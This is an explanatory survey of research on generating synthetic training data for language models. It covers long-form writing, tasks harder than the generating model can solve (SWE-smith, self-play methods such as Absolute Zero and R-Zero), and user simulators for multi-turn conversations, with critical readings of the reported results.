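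Human-written long text may not always be the safer choice for training. Bai and colleagues also took 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, had a model write a request to fit each one, and trained on those pairs. The length score on the longest requests stayed at 0, and quality was lower than with the AgentWrite data. They blamed messy web pages and requests that did not resemble those of real users. LongAlign, by contrast, used human-written texts only as material for the model to read, so their style mattered much less.

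*Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025) reports that AgentWrite tends to overlook material in the middle of a long source text included with the request. The paper's alternative, RAL-Writer, also plans first, but before writing each part it finds relevant passages, favoring those in the middle of the source, and repeats them in the prompt.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *LongWriter-Zero* that training a model on generated text limits it to the quality of the model that wrote the text, so they use reinforcement learning instead. Separate models score each text for length, quality and format, and the quality scorer was trained on human-labeled preferences. In a writing contest judged by another model, their version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 earned a rating of 1,221, while the same base model trained on the LongWriter examples and ordinary chats earned 964. With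 extra pretraining on books, reports and papers, the ratings rose to 1,447 for reinforcement learning and 971 for training on the examples and chats.

The winning versions also planned at length before they wrote, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning was enough by itself. Without planning, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored only 668, well below the one trained on generated examples. Planning therefore seems to have been at least as important as the change of training method.

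This approach suits articles because a plan can set out what each part will cover, and a mistake in one paragraph seldom makes the next one wrong. Conversations are harder. *Modular Techniques for Synthetic Long-Context Data Generation* (Subramanian and Verma, 2025) describes a system that generates a conversation in segments of a fixed number of turns, feeds each segment back in as the start of the next, and joins them together. The conversation can be almost any length, but each turn depends on what the other speaker has just said, and the generator has to continue from its own earlier text, including any mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models without reasoning made more and more errors under that condition.

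## Can a model write tasks harder than those it can solve?

Even a short task can be too difficult for the model that wrote it, because writing a task and answering it are separate abilities. A short program can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but finding the primes from their product is far harder. Whoever sets that problem knows the answer because they started from it. Setting a difficult essay question doesn't supply an answer in this way, so the person who sets it still has to write the essay.

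A hard task is useful for training only if something can supply a correct answer or recognize one. Methods for generating hard tasks differ mainly in where that answer comes from.

### Longer tasks from ten examples

Cui and Wang (2023), in *Ada-Instruct*, found that ordinary self-instruction has trouble even writing the task. They put ten long examples in a prompt and asked GPT-3.5 for more. It wrote tasks of under 100 tokens for HumanEval, a test of 164 short Python problems, and under 60 for GSM8K, although both tests contain longer problems. Asking for harder tasks in the prompt barely helped. A 2024 revision added GPT-4o, which wrote somewhat longer coding tasks, but none above 100 tokens.

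The two researchers then trained a generator on the ten examples instead of showing them in a prompt. For coding, they used Code Llama, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it for at least 25 passes over the examples at a very low learning rate and chose a stopping point meant to prevent memorization. The tasks it wrote matched the target lengths. GPT-3.5 answered 10,000 of them, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Code Llama on the results. The math experiments followed the same steps with Llama 2.

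| Test | No further training | Self-Instruct | Ada-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 43.3% | 47.0% | 65.2% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 28.7% | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| MATH (competition math) | 3.9% | 5.8% | 8.8% |

The gains are large, but length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a problem as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one sentence. Length also explains little of the improvement. Cui and Wang's student model scored 57.9% on HumanEval when trained on 5,000 of the new tasks, all shorter than 90 tokens, and 61.0% when trained on 5,000 of all lengths. Even training on the short tasks worked much better than training on 10,000 tasks from Self-Instruct. A more likely reason for the improvement is that the new tasks resembled the test more closely, since Cui and Wang had chosen the ten examples to match HumanEval's difficulty and put them in its format.

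The comparison also changes both the method and the starting model. The prompted models were OpenAI models that were already instruction-tuned, while the trained generator was an open base model. Part of the difference may therefore come from tendencies the OpenAI models acquired in tuning. LongWriter reported a similar effect, tracing short answers to short training examples.

The second ability, answering, came from a separate model, GPT-3.5, so this was distillation. Many of its answers were wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, only 46.9% of the generated examples passed tests that GPT-3.5 had also written. Training on all the examples worked about as well as training on only those that passed, which fits the tolerance for errors that GPT-3 showed in 2022. These results don't measure whether the generator could have solved its own tasks.

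### How often a model defeats itself

Programming contests allow a more direct test, because experts can judge both whether a problem is solvable and whether its author's solution is right. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a language model altered existing contest problems by adding, removing or changing conditions, and wrote both a fast solution and a slow brute-force one. In about 4.2% of cases, the new problem was sound but the model could not solve it correctly.

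In one of these problems, two rival chains must open as many restaurants as possible on a network of roads. Neighboring junctions can't have restaurants from different chains, and junctions two steps apart can't have restaurants from the same chain. The first rule came from the original problem. The model added the second, which ruled out the usual solution method, and then failed to find a new method.

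A model can write a problem that it can't solve, but it seldom does. The pipeline keeps a problem only if the fast and slow solutions give consistent answers on its test cases. This check raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%. It also discarded the 4.2% that the model wrote but couldn't solve, because it can't distinguish a faulty problem from a faulty solution. Recovering those problems took human experts, who are expensive.

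Most of the altered problems were harder than the originals but still solvable by the model that wrote them. Difficulty rose by an average of 334 points on the scale used by Codeforces, a contest website. On that scale, problems up to 2,000 count as easy or medium, and those from 3,000 count as very hard.

### Making a task harder step by step

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites an instruction to make it slightly more demanding, then rewrites the result, repeating this for several rounds. A request to sort a list of names might become one to sort them by surname, and then to do so while ignoring accents and without using a built-in sorting function. Because each step is small, the method doesn't need a very hard example to start from.

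A rewritten task may no longer make sense. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) lists three common failures: the new version is no harder, it lacks a condition needed to answer it, or it loses a detail from the original. The paper's method looks for signs of these failures in a model's reply. If the reply contains "please provide", for example, the task is probably missing something.

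*WizardLM* describes similar rules. ChatGPT judges whether each rewrite adds anything, and the pipeline drops a task if the reply is shorter than 80 words and contains "sorry". The second rule removes some impossible tasks, but it doesn't catch confident wrong answers. It also removes possible tasks that the model can't do, which are the ones that would take it beyond its current ability.

Tasks can also drift away from anything a user would want. Cui and Wang mapped generated coding tasks by meaning and found that the Evol-Instruct ones lay noticeably apart from the target test. The examples they looked at seemed unnatural, with one constraint piled on another. How much this matters depends on the test. A student trained on 78,000 evolved coding tasks scored 64.0% on HumanEval, only two problems behind the Ada-Instruct student. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the Evol-Instruct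 student scored 64.0% and the Ada-Instruct student 75.5%, but that Evol-Instruct student was a general assistant with no special training for the test.

### Starting from the answer

A model can write a hard task without having to solve it if it starts with a good answer and works backwards to the question. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model on 3,200 human-written examples to predict the instruction from the answer. The model then wrote instructions for 502,000 passages from the web, which served as the answers. *REInstruct* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same step, in which a model was given an article advising travelers to dress modestly and pack light, and wrote a request for safety tips for the last trips of the summer.

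Since a person wrote the answer, it can be better than anything the model could have written. But much web text makes a poor reply. Li and colleagues found that training on the unfiltered pairs did not improve the model, however many they used. They then had the model rate the pairs and kept the best 42,000 or so. With this filtering, more data did improve the model.

Chen and colleagues went further and had a model rewrite each passage as a direct answer. They compared student models by how often GPT-4 preferred their replies to those of an older OpenAI model. A student trained on about 3,000 human examples won 61.7% of the time. Adding 32,000 rewritten examples raised this to 65.4%, while their own version of Li's method, without rewriting, reached 49.2%. But the final text was no longer purely human, because the model that rewrote it had learned from 4,000 answers by ChatGPT.

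Backtranslation also needs a suitable human text for every task. For programming, a generator can start from working code and break it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, did this with 128 Python projects whose existing tests mostly passed. Suppose one of them is a calendar library with a function that returns the last day of a month. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A model or a simple program changes the function, for instance by deleting the line that handles leap years.
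2. The pipeline runs the library's tests. The test for February 2024 now fails, so the change counts as a bug. If every test had still passed, the pipeline would have discarded the change.
3. A language model sees the change and the failed test, and writes a complaint of the kind a user might post, with code that reproduces the error.
4. The task is to fix the library given only the complaint and the broken code. A fix counts as correct if the tests pass again.

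Finding a missing line in a large project can take much more skill than deleting it. The original code also guarantees that a solution exists. The team produced 50,137 tasks for \$1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best coding models at the time, succeeded in only 36% of its attempts on a sample of them.

How the bugs arose affected how much a student model learned. In the comparison below, each student trained on 507 successful solutions and then tried to fix real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test.

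| How the bug was made | Changes that broke a test | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserted a bug on request | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| A model rewrote a function from its description | 35.0% | 8.8% |
| A program made random edits | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| A model undid a real past change | 33.8% | 9.2% |

Of these four methods, inserting bugs on request had the highest yield but produced the least useful training data. The scores have a margin of error of roughly 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the order of the other three methods means little. *BugPilot* (2025) describes many SWE-smith bugs as local disturbances to the code and proposes having an agent create more complex ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes training a model to plant bugs by showing it real fixes in reverse.

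Training an agent takes more than the repaired code, because the agent has to learn how to search for a bug, and the original line of code contains no record of a search. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their main student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 5,016 successful runs by Claude. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. But this too was distillation, so tasks that Claude never solved contributed nothing to the training.

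Simulators go further, because one program can answer many questions. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had models write small programs in which each variable depends on others. For example, a drug might activate a blocker that limits a tumor's growth. One can then ask how large the tumor would have been if the patient had received the drug. A computer answers by working out which hidden conditions fit what happened, changing the treatment and running the program again. A language model that has to trace these steps by reasoning can easily make a mistake.

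The generator adds one variable at a time, and each addition is then checked. In a related test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had to turn a written scale for stroke severity into such a program. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step and in 20 of 100 when it wrote the whole program at once.

Simulators give the clearest evidence that a model can write tasks beyond its own ability. GPT-5 wrote the test simulators, which had up to ten variables with meaningless four-letter names, and the newer GPT-5.5 answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly. The small Qwen model started at 22.5%, but training on simulators it had written itself improved it about as much as training on GPT-5's. It learned only from its own correct solutions, starting with two variables and working up to eight. In a separate experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, this gradual schedule worked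 better than using only easy or only hard questions, as it did for Motwani's chains of math problems.

These questions were hard mainly because they took many steps, though each step was simple. The benefit also carried over only partly to medical variables. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on meaningless variables, close to GPT-5.5's score, but from 18.3% to 31.1% on medical ones, where GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%.

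### Rewarding a model for hard questions

The right level of difficulty changes as the student improves. In proposer-solver self-play, a model acting as proposer writes tasks and a model acting as solver attempts them. Both are trained with reinforcement learning, and the proposer receives a higher reward when the current solver struggles.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, one model plays both roles and Python provides the answers. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out one of the three from the others: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

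$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task, the task gets a reward of 0.875 for one success, 0.125 for seven, and 0 for none. Zhao and colleagues say they want moderately difficult tasks, but the formula gives the highest reward to tasks the solver almost always fails.

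The proposer earns no reward for tasks the solver never solves, which limits how hard its tasks can get. Python could compute the answers to much harder questions, but a solver that never succeeds gets no useful signal from them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) similarly filters out optimization problems that the solver gets right in none or all of eight attempts. Self-play therefore produces tasks that the solver can do sometimes but not reliably. It works well within that range. The coding versions of Zhao's models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters without any human-written tasks.

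Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried self-play without a program to provide the answers. Their proposer writes math questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the official one. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|.$$

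The reward is highest when half the answers agree. Only questions with three to seven matching answers out of ten go into the solver's training data.

Answers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose five of the ten answers are 12, three are 15 and two are something else. The proposer earns the full reward whether the right answer is 12 or 15, and even if the question is too vague to have one. If the right answer is 15, training then teaches the solver to say 12.

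Huang's team took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the standard. The questions became harder, as the solver from the first round got 59% right on the first set and 47% on the third. The accuracy of the official answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. That fall is too large to be chance, but the exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o probably also makes more mistakes on harder questions.

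The solver improved at first despite the wrong answers. The average math score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over the first three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues call the decline in answer quality a potential bottleneck, but these figures don't show that it caused the later drop in scores.

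The same decline appears with images. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), answer accuracy in the VisPlay system fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as its proposer grew stronger. In the paper's alternative, a model describes an image as a list of separate claims, a visual checker tests each one, and templates turn the accepted descriptions into questions with computed answers.

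Other successors try to control what the proposer writes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written examples to the R-Zero loop. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) builds search questions from a graph of linked facts, which makes unanswerable questions less likely as difficulty rises. *CompassPlay* (2026) bases the reward on where a task moves the solver and uses Python or the proof checker Lean to judge the answers. A later decline isn't inevitable, since average scores in *MM-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for images, were still rising after five rounds.

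### Why open-ended tasks are different

A model can write tasks harder than those it can solve when something other than its own problem-solving determines the answer. Python can run a program, a test suite can check a repair, and a simulator can compute what would have happened. This works for puzzles, code, many math problems and questions about artificial worlds.

For most open-ended tasks, no program can compute a good response, and there is no single correct version to restore. A model can easily ask for a 500-turn role-play in which a character hides a secret and slowly loses faith in a friend, but it has no such way to get a good answer. Huang and colleagues describe creative writing and dialogue as difficult for R-Zero. A vote among ten answers can't help much when ten good stories would all be different.

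The obvious substitute is a model that acts as judge. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. How well such a judge works depends on how closely its judgments match people's, and the results on contest problems give reason to doubt that they match well. Human experts' judgments of problem quality had a correlation of 0.71 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had a similar correlation with each other, 0.72, but the correlation between o3 and the humans was only 0.07. Adding a second model as judge would therefore have seemed to confirm the first model's judgments without bringing them closer to the humans'. Judging contest problems takes specialized taste, and models may do better on stories or conversations, but high agreement among models is not evidence that they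 do.

Some parts of an open-ended task can still have a known answer. A generator could insert a contradiction into a human-written story for another model to find, much as SWE-smith inserts bugs into code. This task would be hard and have a checkable answer, but it would train a model to spot inconsistencies, which is only part of the skill needed to write a long story without them.

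## Why are generated multi-turn conversations unlike real ones?

To generate a conversation, a developer usually has two models talk to each other. One is the assistant, and the other, called the user simulator, plays the human. The simulator receives a goal, such as planning a cheap trip to Lisbon, and sometimes a personality, and it writes the opening message. The two models take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a set limit. The developer can then use the transcript as an instruction-tuning example to train a student model to write the assistant's turns. The developer can also train the assistant by reinforcement learning while it talks to the simulator, with a judge scoring each conversation.

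One model can write both the user's and the assistant's turns, though not always well. In *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025), a project on empathetic chatbots, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the user's turns by continuing the text after the marker that opens a user's message. It sometimes wrote as the assistant instead, and the researchers discarded those conversations.

If $c_t$ is the conversation after $t$ exchanges, $u$ is a user's message and $a$ is a reply, the probability of a transcript with $N$ exchanges is

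$$P(\text{transcript}) = \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} P_{\text{user}}(u_{t+1} \mid c_t)\; P_{\text{assistant}}(a_{t+1} \mid c_t, u_{t+1}).$$

Both factors have to be realistic. A weak assistant produces poor replies, while an unrealistic user gives the assistant the wrong things to reply to. Each message also becomes part of $c_t$, so a flaw in one side's message affects what the other writes next.

### Assistants get lost when a request comes in pieces

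People rarely say everything they want in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how assistants handle this by splitting complete requests into pieces. The requests were for code, database queries, math answers and three other kinds of output. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one of the math problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. When the problem is split across turns, the melting comes last. An assistant that answers before that turn will say three hours and later have to abandon that answer.

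Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when a request was spread over several messages than when it was given complete. When the assistant got all the pieces as a list in one message, it kept 95% of its original score, so the rewording did little harm. Performance suffered even when the request was split into just two pieces. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

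The researchers ran each request ten times to separate a model's best performance from its consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same request were about 50 points apart. In the bad runs, assistants tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then stick with their guesses.

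This is more hopeful for training data than the average suggests, because a developer who can check the final answer can keep only the runs that got it right. But a transcript that ends with the right answer may still contain wrong guesses, and a student model would learn those too.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the drop but dispute its cause. In their view, assistants keep their ability and simply misread what the user means. They write the chance of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, as a sum over the user's possible intentions $I$:

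$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C).$$

Liu and colleagues blame the assistant's ability to work out what the task is, rather than its ability to do the task once it is clear. An assistant trained to be helpful guesses what a typical user would want, and if the user doesn't object, it treats the guess as confirmed.

To test this, they added a mediator, a model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% on complete requests and 48.5% on split ones, which rose to 72.6% with the mediator. The mediator followed rules that another model had derived from a few examples, such as assuming that users are dissatisfied with a solution unless they have approved it. With GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score on split requests from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory system that looked up earlier facts raised it only to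 56.5%, so forgetting was not the main problem.

These results support the diagnosis, but not the claim that bigger or better-trained models can't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues argue that the necessary information is missing from the conversation. That may be true in the early turns, but by the end of these tests the simulated user has revealed every piece. The mediator, itself a language model, recovered over half of the loss using a few general rules, so working out what a user means looks like a skill that models can improve at. When developers generate data, the assistant may write better replies if another model first restates the request.

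Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026) reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar effect on questions that require several facts, even when the system could look them up.

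These experiments all simulate the user, but the problem also appears with real questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on patients' medical questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3 by the second follow-up. Some of the decline may have occurred because the follow-ups were harder, since the researchers couldn't hold difficulty constant as Laban's team did.

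### Good assistants make unconvincing users

Developers usually create a user simulator by telling a chat assistant to act like a person. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) showed that this works badly. Assistants learn to write clear, complete and cooperative text, while real users leave things out, phrase requests oddly and stop replying once they have what they need.

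The researchers built an alternative, UserLM-8b, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The training reversed ordinary instruction tuning. Given a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far, the model learned to predict the user's next message, or that the user would end the conversation.

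| Test | GPT-4o told to act as a user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the stated goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation at the right point (out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
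| Keeping to the original goal | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the test of staying in role, GPT-4o played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question and needed help answering it. When the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer, GPT-4o offered one in 61% of cases.

The choice of simulator also affected how capable the assistant appeared. GPT-4o, as the assistant, completed 74.6% of a set of math and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b repeated itself more and added demands, such as a name for a function. It also revealed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, so the assistant sometimes lacked what it needed. Real users also behave this way, so 57.4% is probably closer to real performance, but the experiment did not check this with human users.

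The evidence suggests that a stronger assistant isn't reliably a better simulator. The paper's abstract goes further and states that better assistants make worse simulators, but the evidence for that is mixed. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests and lost on the other three, and the larger of two instruction-tuned Llama models had the same split record against the smaller one. UserLM, by contrast, improved on all six tests when scaled from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

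### Does a more realistic user train a better assistant?

An unrealistic simulator might still be good enough for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, changing only the simulator. The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model told to act as a user with a certain goal. A second version opened with a real user's message. A third had a personality, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. The last was the same Qwen model, fine-tuned on the human messages in WildChat.

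Each training conversation had at most five user messages. Two other models then scored it from 0 to 10, and the scores were the reward for reinforcement learning. Those models were given the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages.

The main evidence comes from 283 people who used the trained assistants to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained by role-play. These last two results have margins of error of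 about four points.

During training, the score of the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that simulator. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant that had trained with that one. Suh and colleagues conclude that the first assistant had adapted to its own simulator's predictable habits. A role-playing model tends to respond to a given reply in much the same way every time, so the assistant gets little practice with the confused, impatient or incomplete messages that people send.

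They also tested whether a larger simulator would help, using WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user tasks, with other models as judges. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one. Margins of error are between two and three points.

| Simulator used in training | Size (parameters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, simplest version | 14 billion | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 14 billion | 59.9% |
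| Role-play with a personality | 14 billion | 61.3% |
| Role-play with a personality, newer model | 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Role-play with a personality, newer model | 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 32 billion | 75.0% |

The newer role-playing models scored much higher on standard tests, but they didn't train significantly better assistants. Even the 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator did better than a role-playing model more than four times its size.

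This failure differs from the ones in math and code, where a stronger generator gets more answers right and so produces better training data. A user simulator has to match what people do, including their vague requests and changes of mind, and a model doesn't get better at that by becoming more helpful or fluent. Instruction tuning may even make it worse. Fine-tuning on real messages supplies the missing information, and a larger model can learn the patterns in them more accurately. Suh and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and one of their measurements supports it, since their larger fine-tuned simulators were better at predicting unseen human messages.

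The unrealistic simulators also did the most harm in creative writing and role-play, where developers have the fewest other ways to check quality. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 11.8 points more in role-play, than the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator. The two assistants did not differ significantly in math and coding.

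In these experiments, the human participants never tried an assistant trained with the better role-playing simulators, which had closed part of the gap on WildBench. The size comparison also covered only models up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest models.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google, compared simulated messages with human ones on ten statistical features of the text, where a score of 1 means a perfect match. Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.51 and 0.51 when role-playing the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, scored 0.64, also role-playing. After fine-tuning on real conversations, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.75 and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 0.86.

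Yet training with the more realistic simulators barely improved the assistants. The study's 1.5-billion-parameter assistant initially met 28.8% of the requirements on WildBench. This rose to 39.8% after training with a role-playing simulator and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. One possible reason is that every training conversation began with a real user's message. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, starting with real messages was enough to raise a role-play-trained assistant's win rate by more than four points. The assistant in this study was also smaller, and no people tested it. There is now good evidence that role-playing models simulate users unrealistically, but how much this harms the assistants trained with them seems to depend on the rest of the training.

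### Planning the conversation in advance

Some developers try to improve generated conversations by giving them more structure. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct write all of the user's questions before any of the replies. The questions follow one of nine patterns, such as problem solving, which moves from finding the cause of a problem to improving the solution. The model then writes all the replies in a single pass, with every question in its context.

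This avoids the mistake in the snowball problem, because the model already has the detail about the melting when it answers the first question. But the simulated user can't react to the replies, for example by complaining about a bad answer or asking what a word in it meant. An early reply may also use something the user hasn't yet mentioned, which a real assistant couldn't do.

The method produced about 15,000 conversations averaging 15 messages each, counting both sides. Chen and colleagues trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them and compared the results with those from training on four other conversation datasets. Judges rated how well each model stayed consistent with its role and topic, out of 10.

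| Base model | ConsistentChat | Best of the other four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.32 | 7.10 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.93 | 6.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.65 | 6.34 |

These gains are between 3% and 5%. The 20% to 30% gain reported in the abstract fits only the comparison with the weakest of the four datasets. The model that wrote the conversations was also one of the two judges. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.63, higher than the version trained on ConsistentChat.

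Chen and colleagues measured how similar a user's questions were within a conversation. ConsistentChat scored 0.915, and LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations, scored 0.817. They count the higher score as an advantage, but real users change the subject, so a dataset can score higher on this measure while becoming less realistic.

Realistic questions aren't enough for a good training set. The models trained on LMSYS-Chat had the lowest consistency scores of all the trained models, perhaps because the dataset's replies came from many chatbots of uneven quality. Real messages are most clearly useful for training the simulator, but the student still needs good replies.

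*Review-Instruct* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the multi-turn format but replaces the user with a group of models that acts more like an examiner. It starts with a question and answer from the 2023 Alpaca dataset. Three reviewer models list the answer's weaknesses, and a "chairman" model turns their comments into a follow-up question. For example, if the reviewers' comments include that an answer about the Great Depression neglects the Federal Reserve, the next question can be about the Federal Reserve's policies. A "candidate" model answers, and the reviewers comment again.

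The follow-up questions were much harder with reviews. GPT-4o rated 51% of the third-round questions as hard, compared with 4% when the chairman worked without reviews. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model trained on the reviewed conversations scored 7.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test, compared with 6.52 when trained on conversations made without reviews. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, it scored 29.7% with reviews and 22.9% without.

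The chairman and the candidate were both Qwen1.5-14B, while the reviewers were newer and larger models, so part of the gain probably came from distillation from the reviewers. The questions may also be less like those of real users, who often can't see what is wrong with an answer and so can't ask about it. Wu and colleagues measured the difficulty and variety of the questions but not their realism. Each conversation had only three rounds.

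### Conversations of hundreds of turns

Real data is much scarcer for long conversations. Suh and colleagues could stop at five user messages because 91% of WildChat conversations are no longer than that. UserLM and Google's simulators trained on at most 2,048 tokens at a time (roughly 1,500 words). Such training includes almost no examples of how people behave after 200 messages with the same assistant.

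Small mismatches may also grow as a conversation gets longer. When Suh and colleagues paired their assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, both assistants did worse in later turns, but the one trained on role-play declined faster, all within five messages. Over hundreds of turns, an assistant's errors can lead to further errors, and characters can drift from their assigned personalities.

The best-known dataset of very long generated conversations is LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024 to test memory. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes it as 50 conversations averaging about 300 turns, spread over as many as 35 sessions. Models wrote the conversations from descriptions of two speakers and a timeline of connected events in their lives, and human annotators checked the results. The timeline gives the models fixed facts to follow, so if one speaker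 changes jobs in March, a session set in June can mention the new job without the model having to find it in the earlier text.

LoCoMo shows that in 2024 models could help produce 300-turn conversations, but only in small numbers and with people checking them. ConsistentChat has about 300 times as many conversations, all far shorter. Researchers still rely on LoCoMo. *ContextFact*, published in November 2026, tests a memory system on ten of the LoCoMo conversations.

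Another way to get a long conversation is to put many short ones in a row. LongMemEval-S, a second memory test, has 500 questions, each with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens. The histories are separate, dated chats between a user and an assistant, and some questions require the model to combine facts from several chats or notice that a fact has changed. This imitates someone returning to a chatbot for months reasonably well, but it is less useful as an example of one long discussion in which each turn builds on the last.

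Joining existing chats also creates problems. *Mem-Gallery* (2026), a dataset of long conversations with images, grouped existing short dialogues by topic to make longer ones. The results were often too short, didn't read smoothly and had weak links between sessions, so they needed further refinement. For the dataset's other conversations, people did the long-range planning. They wrote the main character's profile, an outline of each session and the logic connecting the sessions before a model wrote any dialogue.

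Other recent projects either limit the length of generated conversations or have people correct them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) kept its generated conversations shorter than those its trained annotators wrote, because generated conversations tend to get worse as they get longer. For *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on AI companions, one model played the user, another played the companion, and a third managed changes of topic. People then corrected logical inconsistencies and robotic phrasing, and wrote additional conversations themselves. *MultiChallenge* (2025) is a test set, so its standards are stricter than most training data needs. Its annotators edited or discarded unsatisfactory conversations, and each edited example had to pass two more rounds of human review.

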